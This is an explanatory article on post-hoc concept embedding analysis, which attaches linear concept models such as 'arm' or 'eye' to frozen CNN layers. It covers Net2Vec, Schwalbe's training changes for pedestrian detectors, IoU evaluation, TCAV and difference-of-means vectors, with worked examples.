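# Post-hoc concept embedding analysis: adding concept outputs to a frozen convolutional network

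## What it means to add concept outputs to a trained network

Post-hoc concept embedding analysis is a family of methods for getting an image-recognition network to output scores for properties outside its original task, such as "eye", "wooden" or "striped". "Post-hoc" means that the methods are applied after the network has been trained. A small supervised model, attached to one of the network's intermediate layers, learns to predict the property from that layer's output, without changing the network itself. The methods belong to explainable AI, which aims to make the workings of such systems understandable to people. Most of them apply to convolutional neural networks (CNNs), for years the standard architecture for image recognition.

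A pedestrian detector in a car takes a camera image and outputs boxes, each with the label "person" and a confidence score. An engineer wants to check these boxes using the fact that heads and limbs belong to people. If an arm is visible and no person box covers it, the detector has probably missed someone, perhaps someone half hidden behind a parked van. But the detector has no output for "arm" or "head", because labels cost money and its developers labelled only a few kinds of object. Its input is a grid of colour values, and the numbers it computes between input and output are unlabelled.

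Schwalbe (2022), in *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance*, a dissertation on CNNs in cars, treated this gap as a central practical obstacle because many safety requirements are stated in words ("eyes usually belong to an obstacle"), and a detector's outputs cover only a few of those words. Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022), in *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*, closed the gap for the anatomy rule by attaching small models for eye, arm, wrist, leg and ankle to two ready-made detectors, Mask R-CNN and EfficientDet D1, without changing either detector. Both detectors had been trained on the public photo collection MS COCO. Labeling the body parts took little work because COCO's annotators had already marked the positions of joints and facial features.

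### Filters and activation maps

A CNN passes an image through a stack of layers. In a convolutional layer, small grids of weights called filters slide over the layer's input. At each position, a filter multiplies the values beneath it by its weights and adds up the products. For example, a 3 × 3 filter whose rows are all (−1, 0, 1) gives 0 over an evenly grey patch and 3 over a patch with 1s in the right-hand column and 0s elsewhere, so it responds to vertical edges. In a modern network, training sets the weights. Filters in later layers work on the outputs of earlier ones, so they can respond to patterns far more complicated than edges.

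The output of a convolutional layer is its activation map, a grid of positions with one number per filter at each position. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, listed the sizes for ResNet-50, a widely used CNN. Its input is an image of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each. Several of the later layers output 14 × 14 positions with 1,024 filters. The 1,024 numbers at one position form an activation pixel. Each activation pixel corresponds to a block of 16 × 16 image pixels, though its values also depend on the area around that block. The last layers have a grid of only 7 × 7 positions. A distant pedestrian's eye is much smaller than a 16 × 16 block, which makes small body parts difficult to work with.

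### The concept model and its vector

In this literature, a concept is a property that people can name and label in images. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) sorts the 1,197 concepts in its image collection, Broden, into scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. A label can be a yes or no for the whole image, or a mask marking the pixels where the concept appears.

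A concept model is a small model that predicts one concept from a layer's activations. It is usually a linear classifier, which multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1.

$$s = w \cdot a + b, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

Suppose a layer has only three filters, and training for "arm" produced the weights $w = (1.5, -1, 0.5)$ and the constant $b = -2$. The activation pixel $(2, 0, 1)$ then gets $s = 1.5$ and $p \approx 0.82$, while $(0, 1, 1)$ gets $s = -2.5$ and $p \approx 0.08$. With a threshold of 0.5, the model marks an arm at the position of $(2, 0, 1)$ but not at that of $(0, 1, 1)$.

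The weight vector $w$ is the concept vector, also called a concept embedding or concept activation vector (CAV). It points in the direction in activation space in which the score rises fastest. The concept output is what the model returns for an image. Schwalbe and colleagues applied the same weights at every position, a 1 × 1 convolution, which turns a 14 × 14 activation map into a 14 × 14 mask of scores. They then enlarged the mask to compare it with the image. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, fed the whole activation map to the classifier and got a single score per image. On the ResNet-50 layer above, their version needs 200,704 weights, while the 1 × 1 convolution needs 1,024.

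The attached model sits on a side branch. It receives a copy of the layer's output, while the original output continues through the remaining layers and produces the same boxes as before. Training adjusts only the concept model's weights. Alain and Bengio, who used such classifiers to monitor networks, compared them to thermometers because they measure a network without changing it. Earlier test results for the detector still hold because the detector is unchanged, and an engineer can add a model for "hand" next year without touching the ones for "arm" and "leg". Manually overwriting the arm score also has no effect on the person boxes.

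Because concept vectors from one layer all live in the same space, one can compare them. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors and ignores their lengths:

$$\cos(v_1, v_2) = \frac{v_1 \cdot v_2}{\|v_1\|\,\|v_2\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. If "leg" in the three-filter layer had the vector $(1, -1, 1)$, its similarity to "arm" would be about 0.93. If "sky" had the vector $(-1, 1, 0)$, its similarity to "arm" would be about −0.94. In a real network, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, measured 0.44 between "sink" and "toilet" in a late layer of ResNet-50.

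### Readability, alignment and use

If an "arm" model does well on test images, this establishes readability, meaning that the layer carries information from which a simple model can predict the arm labels. It does not establish alignment, which requires that the score track arms rather than something that tends to come with arms, such as sleeves and torsos. It also does not establish use, which requires that the person boxes change if the arm information in the layer changes. A detector could carry a readable representation of arms and still base its boxes on legs.

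Object shape shows that a property can be readable from a network's layers without being the main basis for its classifications. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) took networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and tested them on 1,200 synthetic images that combine the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a knife with elephant skin. AlexNet, an early and much-studied CNN, chose the label that matched the texture for 41.8% of the images and the label that matched the shape for only 16.4%. Yet they could read shape more accurately than texture from the convolutional layers of an ImageNet-trained CNN.

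The same example shows why alignment matters. Shape and texture vary separately in these images, so a shape classifier cannot succeed by detecting texture. But in ordinary photographs, knives are nearly always metallic, so a "knife shape" model trained on them could score well without being sensitive to outline at all.

Concepts can be readable even from a network that has learned nothing. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) attached linear classifiers to CNNs with random, untrained weights. From AlexNet's last convolutional layer, they could read the colour of simple objects perfectly. For large letters composed of small letters, they could read both the large letter and the small one with more than 60% accuracy, where guessing gives 4.3%. When they trained networks to classify by one property, the irrelevant properties became harder to read but stayed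 above chance. A good readability score is therefore weak evidence of what a network learned in training, unless it is compared with the score from an untrained copy.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues give the most direct warning about alignment. They trained an ordinary image-level classifier for a concept such as "horse", using 50 images with horses and 50 without. They then collected horse-free images that this classifier mistook for horse images, and trained a second classifier to separate those from other horse-free images. Over 148 concepts, classifiers trained this way, without any images of the concept, still detected it with 74% accuracy on average, against 81% for the ordinary classifiers and 50% for guessing. The vectors of the two classifiers had a mean cosine similarity of 0.62, well above the 0.44 for sink and toilet. Much of what an ordinary concept model detects is therefore probably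 context, such as stables, fences and grass. This result applies to models that receive only a yes or no label per image. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found better alignment in models that take account of where the concept lies in the image, which favours using masks, but models trained with masks still need to be checked.

### Where the method came from

Researchers developed the main ideas within about two years. Alain and Bengio attached linear classifiers, called probes, to the layers of a CNN to see how well each layer separated the network's own classes, and noted that other labels would work too. In 2017 Bau and colleagues matched named concepts with single filters by comparing each concept's masks with the regions where a filter responds most strongly. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, found that most concepts need several filters and that one filter often helps represent several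 concepts, so they learned a weighting over all the filters of a layer and treated the weights as an embedding of the concept. Kim and colleagues introduced the term "concept activation vector" with their method TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which they published as a conference paper in 2018. By 2022 there were more than thirty methods. Schwalbe (2022), in *Concept Embedding Analysis*, defined them as methods that associate a concept with vectors or subspaces in one chosen layer, through a simple model that holds for all inputs. This definition also covers networks trained with concepts. Schwalbe calls the branch that uses labelled concepts and leaves the network unchanged "concept localization".

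### Methods that are easy to confuse with it

Heatmaps, or saliency maps, are the most familiar way of explaining an image classifier. They colour the pixels that mattered most for one decision on one image. In a sense they are meant to show what the network uses, but they don't name it, so a bright patch on a bird's wing could mean that the colour, the outline or the pattern counted. *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a main reason why researchers turned to concepts. People also read heatmaps poorly. Kim and colleagues trained networks on pictures with captions written into them, then removed the captions to find out whether each network relied on the picture or the caption. They asked 50 crowd workers to judge the same thing from heatmaps. The workers were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The test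 covered only two heatmap techniques, both from 2017, so the result may not apply to later ones.

Unsupervised concept discovery searches a layer for groups of similar activations, often by clustering image fragments, and a person then examines and names each group. This needs no labels and can find concepts nobody thought to look for. It is the wrong tool for the engineer, though, because nothing guarantees that one of the groups will be "arm". As Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues pointed out, discovery has a practical advantage because researchers have to examine the concepts closely to name them. They rarely look as closely at supervised concept vectors, which already have names.

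Concept bottleneck models come closer because their output depends on the concepts they predict. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained networks that first predict labelled concepts, such as a bone spur in a knee x-ray, and then compute the diagnosis from those predictions alone. A radiologist who corrects the bone-spur value changes the diagnosis, whereas correcting a score on a side branch, such as the arm score, has no effect on the network's output. Training with concepts also makes them easier to predict. On a bird-identification task with 112 attributes, the bottleneck models got 3.1 to 3.4% of attributes wrong, while linear classifiers attached to a standard network got 9.3% wrong. The bottleneck models were somewhat less accurate on the species itself, with an error of 19.9% for the best one and 17.5% for the standard network. Someone free to train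 a new network might well accept that loss of accuracy, but an engineer working with a finished detector does not have that option.

The most confusing name is that of concept embedding models, a variant of the bottleneck design from Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*. Here the network computes two vectors per concept for every image, $c^{+}$ for "present" and $c^{-}$ for "absent", and mixes them according to the predicted probability $p$ that the concept is there:

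$$c = p\,c^{+} + (1-p)\,c^{-}$$

The final classifier takes these mixtures as input, and the whole network trains on the concepts and the task together. An "embedding" in this sense is a vector that the network computes for each image and uses to make its task prediction. In concept embedding analysis, the embedding is the concept model's weight vector, which is the same for every image after training and is not used for the task prediction.

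*Post-hoc* concept bottlenecks fall in between. They keep the layers of a frozen network but replace its final classifier with one that receives only concept scores. They are attractive largely because they reduce labelling costs. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) names the cost of concept labels for every training image as a drawback of the original design, and *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a conversion that needs only a small labelled subset. But the new classifier can give different answers from the old one, so an engineer who converted the pedestrian detector this way would have to test it again.

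## Training a concept model that marks where a concept appears

To add an "arm" output to the pedestrian detector, an engineer first chooses several candidate layers, because it is hard to know in advance which layer's activations make arms easiest to detect. The detector is frozen, so the engineer needs to run each labelled photograph through it only once, storing the activation maps from every candidate layer. Each photograph also needs a mask of the same size, with 1 at every pixel that belongs to an arm and 0 everywhere else.

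The arm model's weighted sums form a small grid of numbers, one for each position of the activation map. Bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps between neighbouring values with weighted averages, enlarges the grid to the size of the mask, and the sigmoid function turns each number into a score between 0 and 1. During training, an optimisation algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the scores differ from the mask. Afterwards the engineer applies a threshold, usually 0.5, to get a yes-or-no mask, and measures how well these masks overlap with the true ones on photographs held back from training. The engineer keeps the arm model trained on the layer that gives the best overlap.

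### A worked example

Take a layer with three filters and an arm model whose weights currently stand at $w = (2, -1, 0.5)$ with the constant $b = -1$. One activation pixel, $(1.2, 0.3, 0.8)$, lies on an arm. Another, $(0.2, 1.0, 0.4)$, lies on the wall behind it. Writing $z$ for the sum before the sigmoid:

$$z_1 = 2 \cdot 1.2 - 0.3 + 0.5 \cdot 0.8 - 1 = 1.5, \qquad z_2 = 2 \cdot 0.2 - 1.0 + 0.5 \cdot 0.4 - 1 = -1.4$$

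The sigmoid turns these into scores of 0.82 and 0.20, so a threshold of 0.5 classifies both pixels correctly. A point halfway between them gets the interpolated value $z = 0.05$ and a score of 0.51, so the model narrowly classifies it as arm. The edges of the predicted masks are rough because neighbouring positions of a 14 × 14 grid are 16 image pixels apart.

The Dice loss is a common way to compare scores with a mask. With $m_i$ for the mask value at position $i$ and $p_i$ for the score there, it is

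$$\text{Dice loss} = 1 - \frac{2\sum_i m_i\,p_i}{\sum_i m_i + \sum_i p_i}$$

Here the mask is $(1, 0)$ and the loss is $1 - 2 \cdot 0.82 / (1 + 0.82 + 0.20) \approx 0.19$. Perfect scores would give a loss of 0. If the arm had been at the second pixel, the same scores would give 0.80. Gradient descent changes every weight slightly to lower the loss. One step of size 1 changes the weights to about $(2.09, -1.04, 0.54)$ and the constant to about $-0.98$, which lowers the loss from 0.189 to 0.177. Training repeats such steps over many images.

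### Why the model is linear, and why a few dozen images can be enough

A photograph contains all the information needed to find an arm in it, since a human annotator can do so by looking. Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025) therefore point out in *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs* that if a "network" simply passed its input on unchanged, a powerful enough concept model could still learn to find arms in its output. One would then have to conclude that the network had learned to represent arms. To avoid this, the concept model must be too weak to do much recognition on its own. A linear model meets this condition fairly well, but it can miss a concept that the layer encodes in a more complicated way, so a poor result is not proof that the information is absent. Fong and Vedaldi named this as the main limit of their method.

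Linearity also keeps the number of weights small. In the networks that Schwalbe and colleagues examined in 2025, a concept model typically had at most 500 weights, while each image supplied at least 16 × 16 = 256 activation pixels, each of them a training example. They trained on ten images per concept for one dataset and fifty for another, which gives about five and twenty-five examples per weight, respectively.

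This count is somewhat generous because neighbouring activation pixels show the same arm in the same light and are far from independent. Small objects are also a problem because few pixels lie on them. A model trained on a few dozen images captures the typical case. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023), in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, found that sets of 50 to 100 images already average out smaller subgroups of a concept. A model for "car" may therefore fit most cars but fit distant ones poorly.

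### Measuring the overlap

Intersection over union (IoU) divides the area that two masks share by the area that they cover together. Set IoU does the same for a whole dataset, adding up all the shared areas and all the combined areas before dividing. For true masks $M_x$ and predicted masks $M'_x$ of images $x$:

$$\text{IoU}(M, M') = \frac{|M \cap M'|}{|M \cup M'|}, \qquad \text{set IoU} = \frac{\sum_x |M_x \cap M'_x|}{\sum_x |M_x \cup M'_x|}$$

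Adding up the pixels across all images before dividing gives large objects most of the weight. Suppose one photograph shows a nearby arm that covers 1,000 pixels. The model marks 1,000 pixels, 900 of them correctly, so the union is 1,100 and the IoU is 0.82. A second photograph shows a distant arm of 20 pixels, and the model marks nothing, for an IoU of 0. The average of the two is 0.41, but the set IoU is 900/1,120, or 0.80. Missing the distant arm completely lowers the set IoU by less than two percentage points, even though that arm could be the more important one for a pedestrian detector.

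Fong and Vedaldi also computed IoU for each image separately and found that the best single filter for a concept such as "dog" or "train" scored 0 on many images, which set IoU does not reveal. They trained and scored each concept only on images that contain it, so an arm model that wrongly marks arms in empty streets would not score any lower. Anyone who wants to use the arm model as an alarm should also test it on images of empty streets.

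Comparisons between concepts have the opposite bias, because the same error in pixels lowers IoU more for a small concept than for a large one. If a mask extends one pixel too far on every side, the IoU is still 0.96 for a square of 100 × 100 pixels but only 0.69 for one of 10 × 10. An "ankle" model will therefore tend to score lower than a "leg" model even when it locates its concept equally precisely.

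A useless model that marks every pixel of every image provides a baseline for set IoU. Its intersection is the area of the concept and its union is the total area of the images, so its set IoU is the share of the total image area that the concept covers. For a concept that covers 4% of that area, the baseline is 0.04.

### Net2Vec

The procedure goes back to Fong and Vedaldi's Net2Vec. They trained on Broden, which has more than 60,000 images and includes masks for 682 of its concepts. Scenes and textures have only image-level labels, so Fong and Vedaldi could not train segmentation models for them.

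Unlike the procedure above, Net2Vec thresholds the activations before training. For each filter, Fong and Vedaldi found the value that only 0.5% of its activations exceed, counted over all images and positions. They then set activations above that value to 1 and the rest to 0. They took the 0.5% cut-off from Bau and colleagues.

The other feature is a loss that compensates for the small size of most concepts:

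$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_i \big[\alpha\, m_i\, p_i + (1-\alpha)(1-m_i)(1-p_i)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the number of images, the sums run over images and pixels, and $\alpha$ is 1 minus the average share of the image that the concept covers. If eyes cover 1% of an image on average, $\alpha$ is 0.99. Each eye pixel then counts 99 times as much as a background pixel, and the two groups have equal total weight. Without this kind of correction, a model could get a good loss by never marking anything.

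Under the corrected formula, a model that marks every pixel gets exactly half the reward of a perfect model, and so does one that marks nothing. Marking a position raises the expected reward whenever the chance of finding an eye there is greater than 1%, so the masks tend to spread. Fong and Vedaldi described the loss as a cross-entropy, the standard loss for yes-or-no predictions, but their formula leaves out the logarithms. Mikriukov and colleagues pointed out that this makes the loss non-convex. A convex loss has no minimum other than the best one, so a long enough training run reaches it from any starting point, but the Net2Vec loss doesn't guarantee this.

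Fong and Vedaldi minimised it with stochastic gradient descent, updating the weights after each batch of 64 images. They used a step size of $10^{-4}$ and 30 passes through the data. The average set IoU for object parts remained below 0.05. In *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings*, Schwalbe (2021) reproduced this result and noted that a model can reach such a low score by marking every pixel. This made Net2Vec hardly usable for the body parts that matter to a pedestrian detector.

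### Schwalbe's changes

Some of the changes that Schwalbe made in 2021 were meant to save computing resources. Finding the threshold for each filter requires its activations for the entire dataset. For the 118,287 training photographs of COCO and a layer with 14 × 14 positions and 1,024 filters, that is about 24 billion activations, and the early layers of a detector are much larger. Schwalbe left out the thresholding and found no noticeable difference. In the later dissertation, the reported change for body parts is less than 0.01%.

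The Dice loss replaced the weighted loss. It needs no $\alpha$, so it doesn't require a preliminary pass through all the masks. Background pixels that the model correctly leaves unmarked add nothing to either sum in the formula, so a large background cannot outweigh a small arm. For an eye that covers 1% of the image, marking everything gives a loss of 0.98, close to the maximum of 1. The Dice loss also fits how researchers evaluate the masks, which is by IoU. As Schwalbe showed in the dissertation, the Dice coefficient of two masks equals $2\,\text{IoU}/(1+\text{IoU})$, so raising one raises the other. But if an image contains no arm, its Dice loss is 1 regardless of the scores, and the model learns nothing from it unless one adds a small constant to the numerator and denominator.

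Schwalbe switched the optimiser to Adam, which gives every weight its own step size and adapts it during training. According to the dissertation, this suits the task because most activations are small. A base step size of $10^{-3}$ and batches of 8 images worked better than the original settings. The smaller batches gave eight times as many updates per pass, and with the larger steps, five passes were enough. Schwalbe chose the optimiser first, then the batch and step size, then the loss, using AlexNet and VGG16, another early image classifier. Because the settings were chosen one after another, an untested combination might do better.

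The dissertation describes two other remedies, which Schwalbe had tried earlier on traffic signs. Training the model first on equal numbers of patches with and without the concept improved results for every loss in the comparison. Softening the masks, so that errors near the edge of an object counted less, did not help the losses it was meant for.

### Body-part masks from keypoints

Broden's images are small, and Schwalbe wanted to test detectors that work on larger ones. COCO has suitable photographs but no masks for arms or eyes. It does label more than 1.7 million joints and facial features, called keypoints, on over 150,000 people. Schwalbe turned these into masks by drawing a dot at each keypoint and, for arms and legs, thick lines between neighbouring keypoints. Schwalbe used the wrist and ankle keypoints to mark hands and feet.

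A nearby arm is thicker in the picture than a distant one, so the line width has to depend on the person's size in the picture. Schwalbe estimated that size from the distances between keypoints, using standard body proportions and an assumed height of 1.7 metres. A limb pointing towards the camera looks shorter than it is, so the method takes the largest available estimate. It produced a size for about 46% of the annotated people, and for the others the line width depended on the image height. Schwalbe also used the sizes to test whether a network represents near and distant people differently.

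These masks only approximate the body parts. According to the dissertation, the method overestimates children's height and so makes their eyes too large, an arm with a missing elbow label gets an incomplete mask, and when something hides part of a limb, the keypoints do not show where the visible part ends. Schwalbe advises against using the masks to train models for safety-critical operation. The masks also limit the scores, because even a model that outlined every arm perfectly would not fully match a mask made of straight lines.

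### How well the new version works

On Broden, the new settings worked clearly better than the original ones for body parts. On the COCO masks, Schwalbe compared AlexNet, VGG16 and the detector Mask R-CNN. All three gave usable concept models for the larger parts, but those for hands and feet remained poor in the two classifiers. Mask R-CNN gave much better results than the classifiers. Its size may not be the only reason, because it had been trained on COCO's photographs of people and received images of 400 × 400 pixels, while the classifiers received 224 × 224.

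Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022) published exact figures for the models they attached to Mask R-CNN and the smaller EfficientDet D1. They used the COCO masks but trained with unweighted cross-entropy because it gave better-calibrated scores. The table lists the set IoU for the best layer at a threshold of 0.5 and at the threshold that worked best on separate validation images. Layer numbers increase with distance from the input.

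| Body part | Mask R-CNN, layer | at 0.5 | best threshold | EfficientDet D1, layer | at 0.5 | best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye | 3 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 5 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Arm | 4 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 6 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Leg | 3 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Ankle | 3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 4 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Wrist | 4 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 6 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

The right baseline for these set IoU scores is a model that marks every pixel. In an image of 400 × 400 pixels, a person 200 pixels tall has eye dots about 5 pixels wide. Both eyes together cover some 40 of 160,000 pixels, so marking everything would score about 0.0003. Compared with that, 0.42 is a strong result, and even 0.06 for ankles shows that the model has found something. The ankle masks are still inaccurate, since at least 94% of the area covered by the true and predicted masks together is in error.

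The threshold matters because most pixels do not belong to the concept. A model trained with plain cross-entropy therefore seldom scores a small body part above 0.5, and the best thresholds in these tests were between 0.16 and 0.32. The Dice loss does not need this adjustment. Averaged over the five body parts in Mask R-CNN, it reached a set IoU of 0.26 at a threshold of 0.5, compared with 0.24 for cross-entropy. With the best thresholds, cross-entropy reached 0.30 and Dice stayed at 0.26. Cross-entropy with Net2Vec's class weights did far worse, reaching 0.05 at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.12 at the best threshold, as would be expected if the weights make the masks spread.

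### The 2025 version

Schwalbe and colleagues nevertheless went back to class-weighted cross-entropy in 2025. Their concepts were whole objects, such as foxes, sofas and buses, which fill much more of the image than an ankle does. This makes the weights less extreme, and the spreading should do less harm. For body parts, the 2022 comparison favours the Dice loss, or plain cross-entropy with an adjusted threshold.

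The rest of their recipe is also simpler. It omits thresholding and uses AdamW, a variant of Adam. It scales both activations and masks to 80 × 80 instead of enlarging everything to the size of the photograph. Mikriukov and colleagues had tested several sizes and chosen 100 × 100 as the best compromise between speed and accuracy. The procedure also works for vision transformers, a newer type of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, once one arranges the patch outputs back into a grid.

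Schwalbe and colleagues tested the method on seven networks, including VGG16, the detector YOLOv5 and three transformer-based networks. In late layers, the mean IoU over all concepts and networks was 0.45, with a standard deviation of 0.26. With that much variation, the average is a poor guide to how well a particular concept will work in a particular network.

The starting values of the weights also affect the result. Mikriukov and colleagues kept the Net2Vec loss but trained a separate model for each of 950 images, which makes failures easy to count. In one layer of YOLOv5, 73% of the models had no overlap with the true mask when every weight started at 1. Starting from 0 cut this to 22%. In another layer, the same change raised the mean IoU from 0.16 to 0.62. With all weights at 0, every position starts with a score of 0.5, and each weight can easily move in either direction. An engineer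 who got an IoU of 0 from one of these layers might have concluded that the layer carried no information about the concept, when in fact the training had failed.

### Choosing the layer and the kernel size

Fong and Vedaldi found better results in deeper layers for most kinds of concept, though not for colours. In the 2025 tests on whole objects, the mean IoU rose from 0.23 in early layers to 0.38 in middle layers and 0.45 in late ones. Body parts can show the same pattern. For DeeplabV3, a network that assigns a class to every pixel, Schwalbe measured 0.42 for legs and 0.35 for eyes in a late layer, but only 0.12 and 0.10 in an early one.

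The coarser grids of later layers can cancel this advantage. Fong and Vedaldi got worse masks from the last layers of GoogLeNet, another image classifier, than from those of VGG16. They attributed this to GoogLeNet's grid of 7 × 7 positions, compared with 14 × 14 in VGG16. An earlier GoogLeNet layer with 14 × 14 positions gave better masks than VGG16.

In line with this, the dissertation concludes from its experiments as a whole that small parts are best read from earlier layers than large ones. The table above supports this only in part. In EfficientDet D1, the best layer for ankles comes before the best layer for legs, but in both detectors the best layer for wrists is the same as for arms. Training a model on each of several layers and comparing the results is safer than relying on the rule. Each model is so small that this takes little computation once the activations are stored. Schwalbe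 and colleagues compare only the outputs of whole blocks of layers, which limits the number of candidates.

A concept model can also use more than one activation pixel at a time. Its kernel size is the area it covers, so a 1 × 1 kernel covers a single position. Whether that is enough depends on how much of the image influences each activation pixel. In Schwalbe's early experiment with traffic signs, the network had only four convolutional layers. An activation pixel in the third layer depended on at most 18 × 18 image pixels, and in practice on fewer, while the digits measured 12 × 18. A concept model using one such pixel could not distinguish a 3 from a 5, but one with a 4 × 3 kernel could.

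Using a larger kernel means assuming that the concept always has about the same size in the image, which is reasonable for a digit on a cropped traffic sign but not for pedestrians at different distances. Kernels with different shapes also have weight vectors with different numbers of entries, so one can no longer compare "arm" with "eye" by cosine similarity. In 2021 Schwalbe tested kernels matched to the size of each body part in AlexNet and VGG16. They brought some improvements, but the best layer rarely changed, and Schwalbe concluded that 1 × 1 kernels are sufficient for networks of that size or larger.

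### Rare and tiny concepts

Fong and Vedaldi found that a model with all filters did worse than the best single filter for about 24% of the concepts in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, and for 8% in the first, even though it could always match that filter by setting its other weights to zero. Most of these concepts had between 10 and 100 training images, or covered less than 1% of the image on average. With few images, the model overfits, meaning it adapts to accidents of the training set. With tiny objects, training was unstable, especially in later layers with their coarse grids. For object parts and materials, the results were best with only eight filters and got worse as Fong and Vedaldi added more, which must be due to the training because extra filters cannot remove information.

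The number of activation pixels that show the concept probably explains why this seems to contradict the finding that ten images can be enough. A dog that fills a third of the picture covers about 65 positions of a 14 × 14 grid, so ten such pictures supply 650 positive examples. An object that covers 1% of the picture fills about two positions, so ten pictures supply only 20 examples, very few for a model with several hundred weights. An engineer should therefore plan for far more images for an ankle or a distant eye than for a dog. Schwalbe had more than 10,000 annotated examples of each body part in each of three size ranges.

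The grid's resolution limits IoU, and adding more images does not change this. If an eye takes up a tenth of one grid cell, even a model that always picks the right cell marks ten times the eye's area, so its IoU cannot exceed about 0.1. Larger input images or an earlier layer give a finer grid. If the engineer only needs to know roughly where the eye is, checking whether the model picked the right cell would be more informative than IoU.

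## Other ways to compute a concept vector, and how stable the result is

The arm model described so far needs a mask for every photograph and returns a mask. An engineer who only has photographs sorted by whether they show arms can still compute a concept vector, using any of several methods. Different methods can give quite different vectors for the same images, and some give a different vector on each run.

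### A classifier on the whole activation map

Kim and colleagues' TCAV method needs a few dozen images that show the concept and a set of random images, but no masks. It flattens each image's activation map into a list of numbers and trains a linear classifier on these lists to separate the concept images from the random images. The classifier gives each image a single score. It is often a linear support vector machine (SVM), which places the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on both sides. The other common choice is logistic regression, which uses the sigmoid function.

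These lists are very long. The last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 has 7 × 7 positions and 2,048 filters, which gives 100,352 numbers per image (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025, *FastCAV*). A classifier trained on 60 concept images and 60 random ones then has more than 800 weights per training image. Many different boundaries separate the training images perfectly, and small chance differences in the data or the training determine which one the classifier learns. Each filter also has a separate weight at every position, so a classifier trained on photographs with arms on the left may do badly when the arm is on the right.

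Averaging each filter's output over all positions before training helps with both problems. It leaves only 2,048 weights, and the score no longer depends directly on where the arm is. But if the arm fills only one of the 49 positions, that position has a weight of just 1/49 in the average, so small concepts are easy to miss.

### The difference of means

A simpler method uses the same two folders and trains nothing. It averages the activations of the images with the concept, averages those of the images without it, and subtracts:

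$$v = \bar{a}_{\text{with}} - \bar{a}_{\text{without}}$$

The vector scores new images as a classifier's weights do, with the threshold halfway between the two means. FastCAV, a version by Schmalwasser and colleagues, subtracts the mean of all the images instead of the mean of the random ones, which gives the same direction when the concept and random groups are the same size.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, arrive at the same vector by turning the classifier's task around. A classifier predicts the label from all the activations together. Pahde and colleagues instead predict each activation $a_j$ separately from the label $t$, and the slope of the best-fitting line is

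$$v_j = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(a_j, t)}{\operatorname{var}(t)}$$

With labels of 1 and 0, this slope equals the difference between the two means. The result is called a pattern-CAV because it describes the pattern of activations that comes with the concept.

A layer with two filters shows why the two approaches disagree. Suppose that an arm raises filter 1 by 2 and has no effect on filter 2, while the brightness of the photograph raises both filters equally. Six photographs give these activations:

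| Photograph | Without an arm | With an arm |
|---|---|---|
| Dark | (0, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Medium | (2, 2) | (4, 2) |
| Bright | (4, 4) | (6, 4) |

The means are (2, 2) without an arm and (4, 2) with one, so the difference of means is (2, 0). This vector points along filter 1 and correctly describes how an arm changes this layer's output. But it is a mediocre detector, classifying only four of the six photographs correctly. The threshold for filter 1 is 3, and the dark photograph with an arm falls below it while the bright one without an arm lies above it.

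An SVM finds the direction (1, −1), which subtracts filter 2 from filter 1. This cancels the brightness, leaving 2 for every photograph with an arm and 0 for every one without, so the SVM classifies all six correctly. But the vector is 45 degrees away from the effect of an arm, which changes only filter 1. The −1 removes the brightness and doesn't mean that arms suppress filter 2.

The gap would be much wider if filter 1 produced numbers ten times as large. The difference of means would still point along filter 1, but the SVM's direction would become (0.1, −1), about 84 degrees away and almost entirely along the filter that does not respond to arms. Putting all filters on the same scale before training reduces this effect, but Pahde and colleagues note that people often skip this step.

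Fisher's linear discriminant shows how a classifier's weight vector relates to the difference of means. Its weight vector is $w = \Sigma^{-1}(\bar{a}_{\text{with}} - \bar{a}_{\text{without}})$, where $\Sigma$ measures how the activations vary together within each group. If all activations vary equally and independently, $\Sigma^{-1}$ changes only the length of the difference of means, so $w$ points in the same direction. In the example, the activations of both filters rise and fall together with brightness, so $\Sigma^{-1}$ turns the vector away from (1, 0).

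The difference of means is therefore better suited than the classifier to describing a concept, but less suited to detecting it. Pahde and colleagues tested this on image pairs that differ only in the concept, such as skin photographs with and without an inserted timestamp, hand x-rays with and without added brightness, and synthetic birds with one part exchanged. They took the change in activations within each pair as the true direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, the difference of means was closer to that direction than the SVM classifier's vector was, but the SVM separated the images better. The test was likely to favour the difference of means, because the true direction was itself a difference between activations with and without the concept. It is still a sensible test of how well a vector captures what adding the concept does to a layer.

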